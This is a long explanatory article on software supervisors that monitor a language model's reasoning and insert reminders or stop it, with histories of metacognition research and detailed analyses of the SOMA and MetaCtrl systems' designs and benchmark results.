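# AI systems that watch a language model work and change its prompts

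## How one AI component can watch and steer another

A second piece of software can supervise a language model while it works on a task. The supervisor reads the model's output, keeps some record of it, and acts on what it finds. It may add a reminder to the model's instructions, replace the plan, undo a step or end the run. The idea is older than language models, and psychologists studying human memory and engineers building speech recognisers both developed versions of it decades ago. It is unusually easy to apply to a language model because the model takes ordinary text as input, so a single inserted sentence can change what it does next.

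The worker is the model that does the task, and the supervisor is a separate component that observes it. The supervisor can be another language model or a twenty-line program that counts error messages. Its monitor estimates how the worker is doing, and its controller decides whether and how to intervene. Some systems use one model for both jobs, which makes them easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways. The monitor can misjudge the worker, and even when its judgement is correct, the controller can choose a remedy that makes matters worse.

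### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, usually a short word or part of a longer one. It writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the tokens before it. The prompt is the text the model receives as input, and it can include instructions, a question, documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt or in the middle of a chain of thought changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Supervisors that work through text use this effect to steer the model without changing the model itself.

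An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, for example to run a test or open a web page. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

The model keeps nothing between calls. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a call does not change them. At step 40 of a task, an agent has access to what happened at step 3 only if the harness has put the text of that step, or a summary of it, into the input. Long tasks outgrow the context window, so the harness has to drop or condense some of the text. In these systems, "memory" means information stored outside the model's current input until a component retrieves it.

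This dependence also makes supervision practical. Apart from what the worker learned in training, all the information it uses passes through the harness, so a component in the harness can read all of it and change any of it before the next call.

### The loop, and an example

The systems have different parts but share a loop. The supervisor observes the working state, which can be the worker's written reasoning, its actions, the tool results and any stored notes, or in some designs the hidden states, which are the numerical activations inside the model as it processes text. The monitor turns this into a judgement, such as the label "stuck" or a probability of failure. The supervisor consults and updates its memory. The controller then picks an intervention, which can always be to do nothing, and the supervisor observes again to see the effect.

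Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that converts dates. It edits the function and runs the tests, and one test fails because the function returns 1 March instead of 29 February. The agent edits the same line twice more and gets the same failure each time. Each edit looks reasonable on its own, and the first failure is now thousands of tokens back in the transcript.

The supervisor in this invented case is a small program inside the harness. After each test run, it stores the name of the failing test and the error text. On the third run, the failure matches two earlier entries, which meets the supervisor's rule that three identical failures mean the worker is stuck. Its memory also holds a note from an earlier task on the same code that a second file has its own copy of the leap-year rule. The supervisor adds a message to the worker's next input, saying that the same test has failed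 three times with the same error and telling the worker to search for other places where the code computes leap years. The worker finds the second file, corrects it and runs the tests. They pass, and the supervisor clears its counter.

This supervisor reliably tracks one fact that the worker was failing to use, and it does so without understanding dates. Few interventions take less work than inserting a reminder. SOMA, in which a fast classifier interrupts a reasoning model, is a modern example. The same message could also do damage. If the third edit had been part of a sound repair that needed a fourth, the message would have diverted the worker from that repair, and the supervisor cannot tell from the error text alone which case it faces.

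### Where the idea comes from

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) described how people manage their own learning, such as how a student decides what to study and when to stop. They split cognition into an object level, where studying and remembering happen, and a meta level, which holds a changing model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, which updates its model. Through control, the meta level starts, continues or ends an action at the object level. They compared the two processes to using a telephone handset, with listening as monitoring and speaking as control.

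Control by itself brings back no information, so Nelson and Narens argued that any such system needs a monitoring component that is logically independent of control. They also described arrangements that lack part of this structure. In a "spylike" arrangement, one component has information about the other but no control over it, like a time traveller who may not affect history. An AI example is a dashboard that logs an agent's failures and changes nothing. In a symmetric arrangement, neither component is the meta level of the other, as when two department chairmen discuss their respective departments. Two AI agents that trade comments as equals are an example.

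A result in the same chapter shows the harm a poor monitor can do. Nelson and Leonesio told people to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test, but the participants recalled just 49% of the items. They probably had a sound rule for when to stop studying but misjudged how well they had learned the items, though Nelson and Narens allowed that motivation may also have played a part.

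In Nelson and Narens's framework, the monitoring level and the level it monitors belong to one person, and the evidence about monitoring comes mainly from people's reports about themselves. Nelson and Narens treated those reports as data with distortions that should be examined. An AI supervisor has one advantage, which is that it can read test results directly instead of relying on the worker model's account. It still needs the same caution when reading a chain of thought, because the text is evidence about the computation behind the answer and may be incomplete or misleading.

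Blackboard systems added an explicit shared memory. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) presented a program for understanding speech and a general framework for coordinating independent processes. Speech is ambiguous at every level, from sounds to words to phrases, and a guess at one level may need revision in light of another. The earlier Hearsay-I tried interpretations one at a time and backtracked when one failed, whereas Hearsay-II kept competing hypotheses together in a shared data structure called the blackboard. Specialist modules watched the blackboard, and when its contents met a module's conditions, that module could add or revise a hypothesis. A control component scheduled the modules.

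BB1, a blackboard system from 1985, also applied the blackboard method to its own control. Some of its modules checked whether problem-solving was going as expected or had stalled, and BB1 could switch strategy if it had. This is close to the full loop of observing, judging and intervening, based on a written record. Magentic-One is a present-day system that works similarly. Its orchestrator records progress in ledgers and uses them to replan.

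### When another step is worth its cost

The telephone handset and the blackboard show how the parts connect, but not when a system should keep working or stop. Rational metareasoning offers a rule for that. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning or another system's. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated each step of a search as a decision, just like an action in the world. A system should therefore keep computing only while the expected gain outweighs the time and resources it uses.

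Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, set it out as a procedure. At any moment an agent has a default action, the one it would take if it had to act now, and some computations it could run first. It keeps running whichever computation has the highest expected net value, and once none has a positive net value it takes the default action. For a single computation, the net value is:

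*expected value of the best action after the computation − expected value of the best action now − cost of the computation*

Reading a worker's transcript is worthwhile only if some possible finding would change what happens next. The same applies to testing a patch. Suppose a coding agent has two candidate patches and can submit only one. A correct patch earns 10 points and a wrong one earns none. Patch A has a 60% chance of being correct and patch B, independently, has a 50% chance. Submitting A untested earns 6 points on average. A thorough test would show whether A is correct, so the agent could submit A if it passes and B if it fails. This would earn 8 points on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5), a gain of 2. The agent should therefore run the test if the time it takes is worth 1 point, but submit A untested if that time is worth 3. Without patch B, the test would gain nothing, because the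 agent would have nothing better to submit if A failed.

Russell and Wefald tried the approach on the board game Othello. Their program chose search steps in order of estimated value. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate a position, so the advantage came from how Russell and Wefald's program chose which positions to examine.

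The estimate of the gain is the weak point. The Othello program valued each step as though it were the last, and Russell and Wefald showed in the same paper that this assumption does not hold in general. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explained in *Selecting Computations* that, as a result, a rule that looks one step ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the choice of action.

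As an example based on their model, suppose an agent's current method succeeds 70% of the time. The agent has no information about a rival method, so every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A success is worth 100 points, and each trial of the rival deducts half a point. One successful trial raises the rival's estimated success rate to two thirds, still below 70%, so an agent that plans only one trial ahead would never try it. Two successes in a row have a probability of one third and raise the estimate to 75%, a gain of 5 points over the current method. The expected gain is therefore about 1.7 points. The expected deduction is only 0.75 points, because the agent runs the second trial only if the first succeeds, so it should try the rival. A supervisor that scores each of a worker's steps by its immediate benefit is liable to make the same error and cut off approaches that need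 two or three steps to produce a benefit.

Hay and colleagues also proved that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the patch example, knowing everything about both patches would be worth 2 points and each test subtracts 1 point, so the best policy averages at most two tests. In some problems a single run can still go on much longer, though the probability falls rapidly with length, so guaranteeing a limit also requires the harness to impose a fixed budget.

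De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to chains of thought in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, treating each reasoning token as a computation. They scored a chain by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token, and trained models on the chains that scored above average. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, average output was 146 tokens, compared with 215 under STaR, a training method that rewards correct answers regardless of length. Accuracy was 63.5 against 61.9, a difference within the error margins. Computing the score requires the correct answer, which is available to a trainer but not to a supervisor in the middle of a real task. The supervisor must instead infer the likely gain from signs such as repeated errors.

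*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) presents its equations as an ideal and does not assume that anyone can solve them efficiently. In the standard formalism, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) follows, a computation has no effect on the outside world, and its only drawback is the thinking it requires. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also weighs benefits against drawbacks, but it treats tool calls separately from pure computation. An agent may need a real interaction to obtain an observation, and a tool may act on the interface while it returns information, so a check can change what the agent is examining.

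### Four design choices

Supervisory systems vary in what the monitor reads, what the system remembers, what the supervisor may change, and who has the last word.

The information a monitor reads determines what it can miss. Actions and test results are solid evidence, but they are available only after the worker has acted. Written reasoning is available sooner but may leave out what matters. Hidden states can be read while the model is still producing text, but this requires access to the model's internals, which customers don't have for most commercial models they use over a network.

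Memory can be as simple as the failure counter in the coding example, which is useless once the task ends. It can also be a record of facts and plans for one long job, or a store of lessons for later tasks. Entries that are kept longer can help more often, but they are also more likely to become outdated. For example, if somebody merged the two files, the note about the second file would send the worker on a pointless search.

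A supervisor may only be able to add a message, or it may also be able to rewrite instructions, replace the plan, undo actions and end the run. Its mistakes generally do more harm as its powers grow. A worker can often carry on after an unhelpful reminder, but if the supervisor stops a run by mistake, the run is lost unless something restarts it.

Designs differ in who has final control. An inserted message is only more text in the prompt, so the worker may not follow it, but the worker can't ignore a stop that the harness enforces. Some designs let the worker proceed only with the supervisor's approval, and some place a person above both. Final control matters most when the supervisor is itself a language model, because it also makes errors, and may make the same ones as the worker if both run on the same model. In the coding example, the supervisor could insert its message but could not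 accept or reject a patch. The worker decided what code to write, which was then tested for correctness.

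## SOMA: a fast classifier that interrupts a reasoning model

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supervises a worker while it is still writing its chain of thought, and targets two faults of reasoning models. The first is overthinking, where a model keeps checking an answer it has already reached. This wastes tokens and can make the model abandon a correct answer. The second is giving a definite answer to a question that lacks the necessary information, often after the model has written that something is missing. Both faults are visible in the text, so a component that only reads text can look for them.

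SOMA's monitor is a commercial classifier called Jev, and the controller is a few lines of arithmetic. Neither needed training for this task, whereas a system such as MetaCtrl trains its controller. The workers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Distill below).

### Jev and System One models

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), called it a "System One model", after psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). A program sends Jev some material and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. It can pick from a list of options, place a text on a rating scale or estimate how likely a statement is to be true. SOMA uses only true-or-false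 questions.

Almeida gave response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of 4.2 US cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that price, a supervisor can afford to run the same query many times during one task. According to Qian and colleagues, developers had mostly used such models as gates. In that role, the classifier decides whether a slower model should handle a request and is not used again. SOMA instead queries the classifier repeatedly until the worker finishes reasoning.

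### From a reading to a takeover

The worker writes 256 tokens of reasoning, continues to the next line break (for at most 128 more tokens) and pauses. SOMA then sends Jev the task, the reasoning so far and a plain-English statement about that reasoning. If this input exceeds 2,048 tokens, SOMA keeps the whole task and drops the oldest reasoning. Jev returns *p*, its probability that the statement is true.

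The controller converts *p* into log-odds. The odds of a statement are its probability of being true divided by its probability of being false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

*logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))*

It is zero at 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. The controller keeps a running score *S*, which starts at zero, and updates it after each reading:

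*S = max(0, S + logit(p))*

The rule follows a test that E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a persistent change in a series of measurements. Without the floor at zero, a long stretch of good reasoning would build up a large negative score, and the worker could then go in circles for thousands of tokens before *S* turned positive.

When *S* first rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder into the worker's reasoning and resets *S* to zero, so that *S* counts only what happens after the reminder. If *S* then reaches a threshold *h*, the controller takes over by ending the worker's thinking and writing the opening of the response. If a reading leaves *S* at zero, the episode ends, and the controller inserts a new reminder the next time *S* rises.

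Suppose Jev returns 0.6. The logit is 0.41, so the controller inserts the reminder and resets *S*. If the next two readings are both 0.7, *S* rises to 0.85 and then to 1.69. For overthinking, Qian and colleagues set *h* at 0.25 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for R1-Distill, so the controller would take over from Qwen3-8B at the first 0.7 and from R1-Distill at the second. If that second reading were 0.2 instead, *S* would drop to zero and R1-Distill would keep going.

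Qian and colleagues describe a takeover as a response to behaviour that persists after the reminder. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold of 0.25 is low enough that a single reading of about 0.56 after the reminder can reach it.

### What Jev looks for

Only the statement, reminder and takeover text differ between faults. For overthinking, Jev judges whether the worker already has a final answer but "keeps re-verifying it" without naming a remaining concern. The reminder says the worker may be repeating itself and asks it to consider whether its recent checks are useful. A takeover ends the worker's thinking, inserts a "Final Answer" heading and leaves it 64 tokens to write the answer.

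For unanswerable questions, the statement is that the reasoning has identified missing or contradictory information but "is still trying to produce a definite answer". The reminder prompts the worker to check once more whether the problem gives all the information needed. The takeover is much more forceful than the one for overthinking, because it inserts a sentence declaring the problem unanswerable, fills in "I don't know" as the answer and lets the worker write only the reason.

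Both statements pair something that has already appeared in the text with something the worker is still doing. They become false once the worker changes course, so the next reading shows whether the reminder had an effect. Jev never sees the reminders, and neither statement requires it to judge whether an answer is correct or a question is answerable. That limit seems wise given the results of *Jev in Medicine* (2026), a test that included 162 questions where the right response was to admit not knowing. Jev did so on only 10.5% of them. SOMA instead relies on the worker to express doubt, which Jev only has to detect.

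One test question asked for the value of a fraction with 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 34 as the numerator and 3 + 6 + 9 + …, with no last term, as the denominator. Without SOMA, Qwen3-8B pointed out the missing term in its first paragraph but went on for 6,148 tokens and answered 2/3, assuming that both series had the same number of terms. With SOMA, the first reading was 0.63, which triggered the reminder. The worker kept looking for an implied endpoint, and readings of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.94 raised *S* to 6.48, above the threshold of 4 for this fault. The takeover led to a refusal after 1,392 tokens that correctly gave the missing endpoint as the reason.

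### Choosing the threshold

The worker cannot undo a mistaken takeover, so Qian and colleagues chose each threshold to minimize disruption, meaning the number of practice questions the worker got right on its own but wrong under SOMA. They tested twelve thresholds, from 0.25 to 12. On the unanswerable-question task, "right" meant refusing an unanswerable question or solving an answerable one, so false refusals also counted as disruption. When thresholds tied for the least disruption, they took the smallest, since a smaller threshold stops the worker sooner and saves more tokens.

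They repeated this for each worker and each fault, with 200 questions each time. For overthinking on Qwen3-8B, the chosen threshold led to 161 takeovers, which spoiled one answer and corrected three. R1-Distill had 70 takeovers, which spoiled two answers and corrected three. For unanswerable questions, the chosen threshold was 4 for Qwen3-8B, where SOMA spoiled three answers and corrected 18, and 3 for R1-Distill, where it spoiled one and corrected 31.

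The choice of threshold depends on very small counts. The rule gave 1.5 for R1-Distill because every lower candidate spoiled at least three answers out of 200 instead of two. A different sample of questions could easily have produced a different threshold.

Since a takeover ends the run, testing twelve thresholds directly would have taken twelve runs per question. Qian and colleagues instead ran the worker once per question, with reminders but no takeovers, and found the pause at which *S* would first have reached each threshold. For overthinking, they inserted the takeover text at that pause and let the worker write its answer. For unanswerable questions, they scored the case as a refusal, because the takeover text determines the outcome. They got the final test results the same way. The answers should match those of a live system, because the worker's text up to the pause doesn't depend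 on whether takeovers are switched on. However, this method doesn't measure the live system's speed.

### Results on the two workers

The overthinking test covered 2,117 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics and science. The test on unanswerable questions used two sets of mathematics problems, SUM and UMWP, each half answerable and half not.

| | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with SOMA | R1-Distill alone | R1-Distill with SOMA |
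|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking: accuracy | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Overthinking: mean tokens | 4,232 | 36% fewer | 3,386 | 16% fewer |
| Refusals of unanswerable questions | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| False refusals of answerable questions | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 88.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% |

SOMA reduced overthinking without lowering average accuracy. The evidence that it improves accuracy is much weaker. Qwen3-8B's gain of 0.3 points is about six questions. Qian and colleagues report their largest gains on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where Qwen3-8B rose from 66.7% to 73.3% and R1-Distill from 36.7% to 45.0%. The AIME set has only 60 questions, so those gains are four and five questions, and the models attempted each question only once.

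The scores with and without SOMA also come from separate random samples of the worker's reasoning, so some of the difference between them is luck, which could favor either score. On one question about a geometric sequence, R1-Distill alone finished with the correct answer after 1,679 tokens. In the supervised run, it had written more than 2,800 tokens and made an arithmetic mistake before SOMA inserted anything. On AIME, SOMA cut R1-Distill's tokens by only 1%, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain the higher score.

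DEER, another method of stopping early, stops once the worker is confident in a trial answer. It saved 54% of tokens on Qwen3-8B and 26% on R1-Distill, but average accuracy fell by 2.9 and 6.3 points. Dynasor-CoT stops when several trial answers in a row agree. It was marginally more accurate than SOMA on both workers and saved 6% of tokens on Qwen3-8B and 13% on R1-Distill. SOMA did clearly better on Qwen3-8B, where it saved six times as many tokens as Dynasor-CoT at almost the same accuracy, but the two were close on R1-Distill.

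The gains on unanswerable questions are larger, and so is the harm. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the questions the worker receives are unanswerable. In the test, half were. If only 50 in 1,000 were unanswerable and the rates for Qwen3-8B carried over, SOMA would add about 8 correct refusals and lose about 36 correct answers. If the two count equally, SOMA breaks even when a little under one question in five is unanswerable. Calibrating on a realistic mix of questions would probably raise the threshold and reduce both false and correct refusals.

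It is also unclear how much Jev contributes here. Qian and colleagues tested statistical early stopping, which counts words that express uncertainty and stops the worker when they are unusually frequent. The method has no stopping action of its own, so they gave it SOMA's refusal text. It reached a refusal rate of 85.8% on Qwen3-8B and 62.7% on R1-Distill, against SOMA's 87.2% and 59.4%, with slightly more false refusals on both. For this fault, a word counter does about as well as a frontier classifier. The case for Jev is that a developer can point it at a new fault by writing a new sentence, although there have been only two such sentences so far.

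### What the reminders do and what the takeovers do

Qian and colleagues also ran SOMA with each kind of intervention removed, on a subset of the test questions. The takeover-only version had its own calibrated thresholds.

| | Qwen3-8B: tokens (overthinking) | Qwen3-8B: refusals (unanswerable) | R1-Distill: tokens (overthinking) | R1-Distill: refusals (unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6,745 | 72% | 5,299 | 36% |
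| Reminders only | −16% | 74% | −3% | 32% |
| Takeovers only | −22% | 89% | −11% | 61% |
| Both | −42% | 92% | −15% | 60% |

On unanswerable questions, nearly all of the increase in refusals comes from the takeovers. Reminders alone barely changed the refusal rate, and on R1-Distill the rate fell. A reminder was enough in a minority of cases. For example, when an expression had a number missing after a minus sign, R1-Distill rechecked the problem after the reminder, concluded that it lacked information and refused without a takeover. But a worker that has already written down a doubt and continued anyway will usually continue after a message asking it to reconsider that doubt.

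The improved refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about the worker's judgement, because SOMA detects a doubt in the text and writes the refusal for the worker.

Reminders matter more for overthinking. With Qwen3-8B, reminders alone saved tokens, and combining them with takeovers saved almost twice as many as takeovers alone. Calibration explains part of this. It set the threshold at 6 without reminders and 0.25 with them, and the controller took over on 101 practice questions without reminders and 161 with them. A reminder also lets the worker name a specific concern, and if it keeps checking without naming one, there is better reason to stop it. The extra saving may have lowered the score, which was 94.1% with takeovers alone and 92.5% with full SOMA.

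The takeovers that went wrong show that the statements don't capture whether a check is about to find an error. In the geometric-sequence question, R1-Distill's slip had led it to 81/625 instead of 243/625. It began to recheck the result, Jev gave 0.62 and then 0.85, and the controller took over and made the wrong answer final. The classifier had judged the statement correctly, since the worker was rechecking an answer without naming a concern, but this check was about to find the error. When Qian and colleagues let the same run continue, the next reading fell to 0.19 and the worker reached the correct answer. The controller had stopped a computation whose benefit was one step further on, which is the mistake Hay and colleagues described in rules that look one step ahead.

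A false refusal by Qwen3-8B has a different cause. The question gave a polynomial divisible by *x* − 3 and asked for another factor. The worker found the intended one, 3*x*² + 4, but then wrote that the question might be missing a list of answer options. After the reminder, Jev gave five readings between 0.66 and 0.72. None was high, but together they raised *S* to 4.15, over the threshold of 4, so SOMA refused a question that the worker had solved.

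Adding log-odds treats each reading as independent evidence. If the readings were independent, a score of 4 would mean odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the statement. In SOMA, each reading covers mostly the same text as the one before, with 256 to 384 new tokens at the end, so the same sign of trouble can be counted five times. Raising the threshold compensates for this on average, but it can't distinguish repeated counts of one sign from several separate signs.

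### How far Jev's probabilities can be trusted

The update rule uses Jev's probabilities without adjusting them, so it matters whether they are calibrated. If a classifier is calibrated, about 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7, for example, turn out to be true. TypeSafe claims that Jev is calibrated, and two independent evaluations tested the version that SOMA used.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. On single yes-or-no questions, Jev was slightly under-confident. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while 51.8% of the correct answers were "yes", and the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.052. That is a good result overall, but true statements often scored below 0.5, which is awkward for SOMA. In a small test on detecting prompt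 injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions), Jev ranked attacks above harmless messages almost perfectly, yet it gave half of the attacks a probability below 0.5.

SOMA treats a rating of 0.5 as neutral for every worker and every fault. If Jev steadily rates a real fault at 0.45, *S* stays at zero and SOMA sends no reminder. Tuning *h* doesn't help, because *h* only matters once *S* has risen. Deußer and colleagues got large improvements on some tasks by tuning the cut-off itself, and SOMA could do the same with its neutral point. Low ratings may be one reason R1-Distill's refusal rate on UMWP hardly changed, from 48% without SOMA to 49% with it. The worker may also have seldom written down its doubts on those questions.

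Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on 365 artificial items for which the right probability is known exactly, such as drawing one kind of object from a set in which 80% are of that kind. Jev's probabilities were off by 0.08 on average for yes-or-no questions and by 0.24 when the same questions were posed as a choice between "True" and "False", so SOMA uses yes-or-no questions. Rewording a problem without changing its meaning shifted the yes-or-no probabilities by 0.04 on average.

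An error of 0.08 in Jev's reading changes *S* more when the reading is near 0 or 1, because log-odds change faster there. If the right reading is 0.5 and Jev returns 0.58, *S* gains 0.32 too much. If the right reading is 0.9 and Jev returns 0.98, *S* gains 1.7 too much, which is more than the overthinking threshold for R1-Distill.

Neither evaluation tested Jev on another model's reasoning, and good calibration elsewhere may not carry over. Molas (2026) pointed out in *Jev can't be calibrated* that calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so a classifier can be calibrated on one company's emails and miscalibrated on another's. Qian and colleagues set a separate threshold for each worker and fault, which partly addresses this problem.

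Another doubt about the benchmarks is that Jev may have been trained on their questions. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev, which does no written working, correctly answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions in MMLU, a well-known exam benchmark, and 91.3% of the rest. Two open models did worse on the calculations than on the rest, as one would expect. Deußer and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that Jev had been trained on the questions, but they could not confirm it. SOMA's overthinking test also uses old, public benchmarks, and a classifier that had memorised the answers might be better at detecting when a worker can safely stop. In the geometric-sequence case, at least, Jev showed no sign of having memorised the answer.

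All of SOMA's results come from this one classifier, which TypeSafe hosts and can change. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the company has not published the classifier's architecture, training data or training reward. An update could shift the readings while SOMA's thresholds stay the same. Substitutes exist, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured an average calibration gap of 0.019 for the newer Jev 1.14 and 0.024 to 0.031 for three rival models. Nobody has reported how SOMA performs with any of them.

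Qian and colleagues also did not measure how long SOMA takes, and they counted only the worker's tokens. Deußer and colleagues recorded an average of 0.36 seconds per request, mostly with shorter inputs than SOMA sends. SOMA pauses the worker roughly every 300 tokens, so a typical run in the overthinking test would have about nine pauses and about three seconds of waiting. The delay matters more than Jev's fee, which would be under a tenth of a US cent for that run. SOMA saved about 1,500 tokens per question on Qwen3-8B but only about 540 on R1-Distill. On these rough figures, if R1-Distill generates more than about 160 tokens a second, it would finish later with SOMA than without it, despite writing less.

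## MetaCtrl: a trained controller that tells a model when to hurry or stop

SOMA's controller is a fixed formula, whereas the one in *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a small language model trained on the results of its own interventions. It reads the worker's chain of thought as it grows and decides whether to leave the worker alone, hurry it or stop it. The controller has 4 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), fewer than any of the workers it supervises. The workers are frozen, meaning their weights don't change during training.

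### Four commands

The worker writes its first paragraph unsupervised. From then on, the harness pauses it wherever a paragraph ends with a full stop or a question mark. The controller sees the problem and the reasoning, and replies with one of four commands:

- *Continue* adds nothing.
- *Fast-think* adds a sentence about keeping to the essential derivation and avoiding repetition.
- *Skip-think* adds a sentence about solving the problem with the minimum necessary reasoning and moving to the answer.
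- *Stop-think* adds a sentence that begins "The reasoning is sufficient". The worker then writes one short conclusion, and the harness closes the chain of thought.

In one test problem, the worker had to find *z* + 1/*z* + *z*² + 1/*z*² for a complex number *z* with *z*⁵ = 1 and *z* ≠ 1. Without MetaCtrl, it found the answer, −1, then derived it again with trigonometry and with specific values of *z*, using 7,043 tokens. With MetaCtrl, it received one fast-think near the start and a stop-think just after it had written −1 with a question mark, and it finished in 957 tokens. In a simpler problem about handshakes between six witches and ten sorcerers, stop-think arrived before the worker had written any answer, and the worker multiplied 6 by 10 in its concluding sentences. SOMA's statement about overthinking is true only after the worker has written an answer. MetaCtrl can stop the worker before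 then, which can save more tokens but is riskier.

The timing of the pauses affects both output length and accuracy. When Wen and colleagues let the controller intervene every 300 tokens instead of at paragraph breaks, output grew on all five benchmarks and nearly tripled on one. Letting it intervene at transition words cut output by 65% to 84%, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, dropped from 85.2% to 71.2%.

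MetaCtrl uses one model as both monitor and controller, and that model outputs only a command. An engineer can check SOMA's readings against what the worker was doing, but MetaCtrl gives no probability to check. If it stops a run too early, the engineer cannot tell whether it misread the reasoning or read it correctly and chose the wrong command.

### Learning from whole runs

Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Their method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several attempts at the same problem.

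The training set was 7,500 mathematics problems with known answers, and the controller supervised eight runs of each. During training the worker always chose its most probable next token, so the runs differed because the controller had issued different commands. A wrong answer scored −1, whatever its length. A correct answer scored:

*reward = 1 + 0.5 × e, where e = (longest − own length) / (longest − shortest)*

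"Longest" and "shortest" refer only to the correct runs in the group. Suppose three of the eight runs are correct and take 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their values of *e* are 1, 0.5 and 0, so their rewards are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. With five wrong runs, the average is about −0.16, so the correct runs get +1.66, +1.41 and +1.16, and each wrong run gets −0.84. Training makes the commands in a run with a positive result more likely in similar situations and the commands in a negative run less likely. Even the longest correct run is two points ahead of any wrong one, while brevity is worth at most half a point. If all eight runs are correct, their results differ only by length, and training makes the commands in the long runs less likely. If all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the controller learns nothing from that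 problem.

Scoring complete runs avoids the mistake that Hay and colleagues described in rules that look only one step ahead. If the controller lets a check continue and the check corrects the answer ten paragraphs later, the *continue* decision gets credit. As with De Sabbata and colleagues' score, calculating the reward requires knowing the correct answer, but the controller doesn't need that answer once it is trained.

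MetaCtrl's training crudely gives every command in a run the same credit, so a bad command in a run that succeeds by luck is reinforced along with the good ones. The length bonus also depends on how a run's length compares with others in its group. If the only correct runs in a group took 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, they would earn the same bonuses as runs of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens.

Training mostly taught the controller not to intervene. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the untrained 4B model chose *fast-think* 86.9% of the time and *continue* 0.6% of the time. After training, it chose *continue* 77.2% of the time. It was also more cautious on harder problems, with *stop-think* falling from 15% of commands on the easiest level to 5% on the hardest. The reward may explain this, since the controller learns only brevity on easy problems with eight correct runs, while on harder ones it learns mainly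 to keep the answer correct.

### Half the tokens, and a less certain gain in accuracy

The main results are averages over four benchmarks in mathematics and science. Wen and colleagues trained the controller with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the worker, then applied it to the other workers without further training.

| Worker | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47.3% |
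| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −53.7% |

MetaCtrl greatly reduces token use on every worker. Wen and colleagues also accounted for the time spent running a second model, which was not measured in the SOMA experiments. With Qwen3-8B and the controller sharing one graphics processor, the average time per MATH-500 question still fell from 31.6 to 16.0 seconds.

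The gain in accuracy on the 7B worker deserves more suspicion. Much of it comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 32.8% to 42.4%. But most of the large untrained models that Wen and colleagues tried as controllers also reached 38% to 40% on these questions, even though they lowered most of the mathematics scores. ACTS, an earlier trained controller that they reran, reached 40.9% without saving any tokens. Since nearly any controller helps, good judgement about when to intervene probably doesn't explain the gain. The worker may often have failed to finish its answer when running alone. The test conditions may also have differed, since Wen and colleagues took many of the comparison figures from two earlier papers, apparently including those for the worker alone, although they tried to match the settings.

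AIME 2024 is the other large contributor, where the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two questions out of 30. Wen and colleagues also trained controllers with four other reward settings, and with each of these the worker scored between 30.7% and 44.0% on AIME, worse than with no controller. Some of those scores, such as 40.7%, can't come from a single attempt at 30 questions, so they must be averages over several attempts. The 56.7% equals 17 out of 30 and may come from a single attempt. The increase on MATH-500, from 85.2% to 88.0%, is smaller but is based on 500 questions.

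These results don't establish that MetaCtrl is better than SOMA, which saved 36% of tokens on Qwen3-8B, because the two teams used different questions and settings. Those differences matter, since the early-stopping method DEER lost 2.9 points on Qwen3-8B in the SOMA experiments, while Wen and colleagues report a gain of 1.0.

### Large untrained controllers did worse than none

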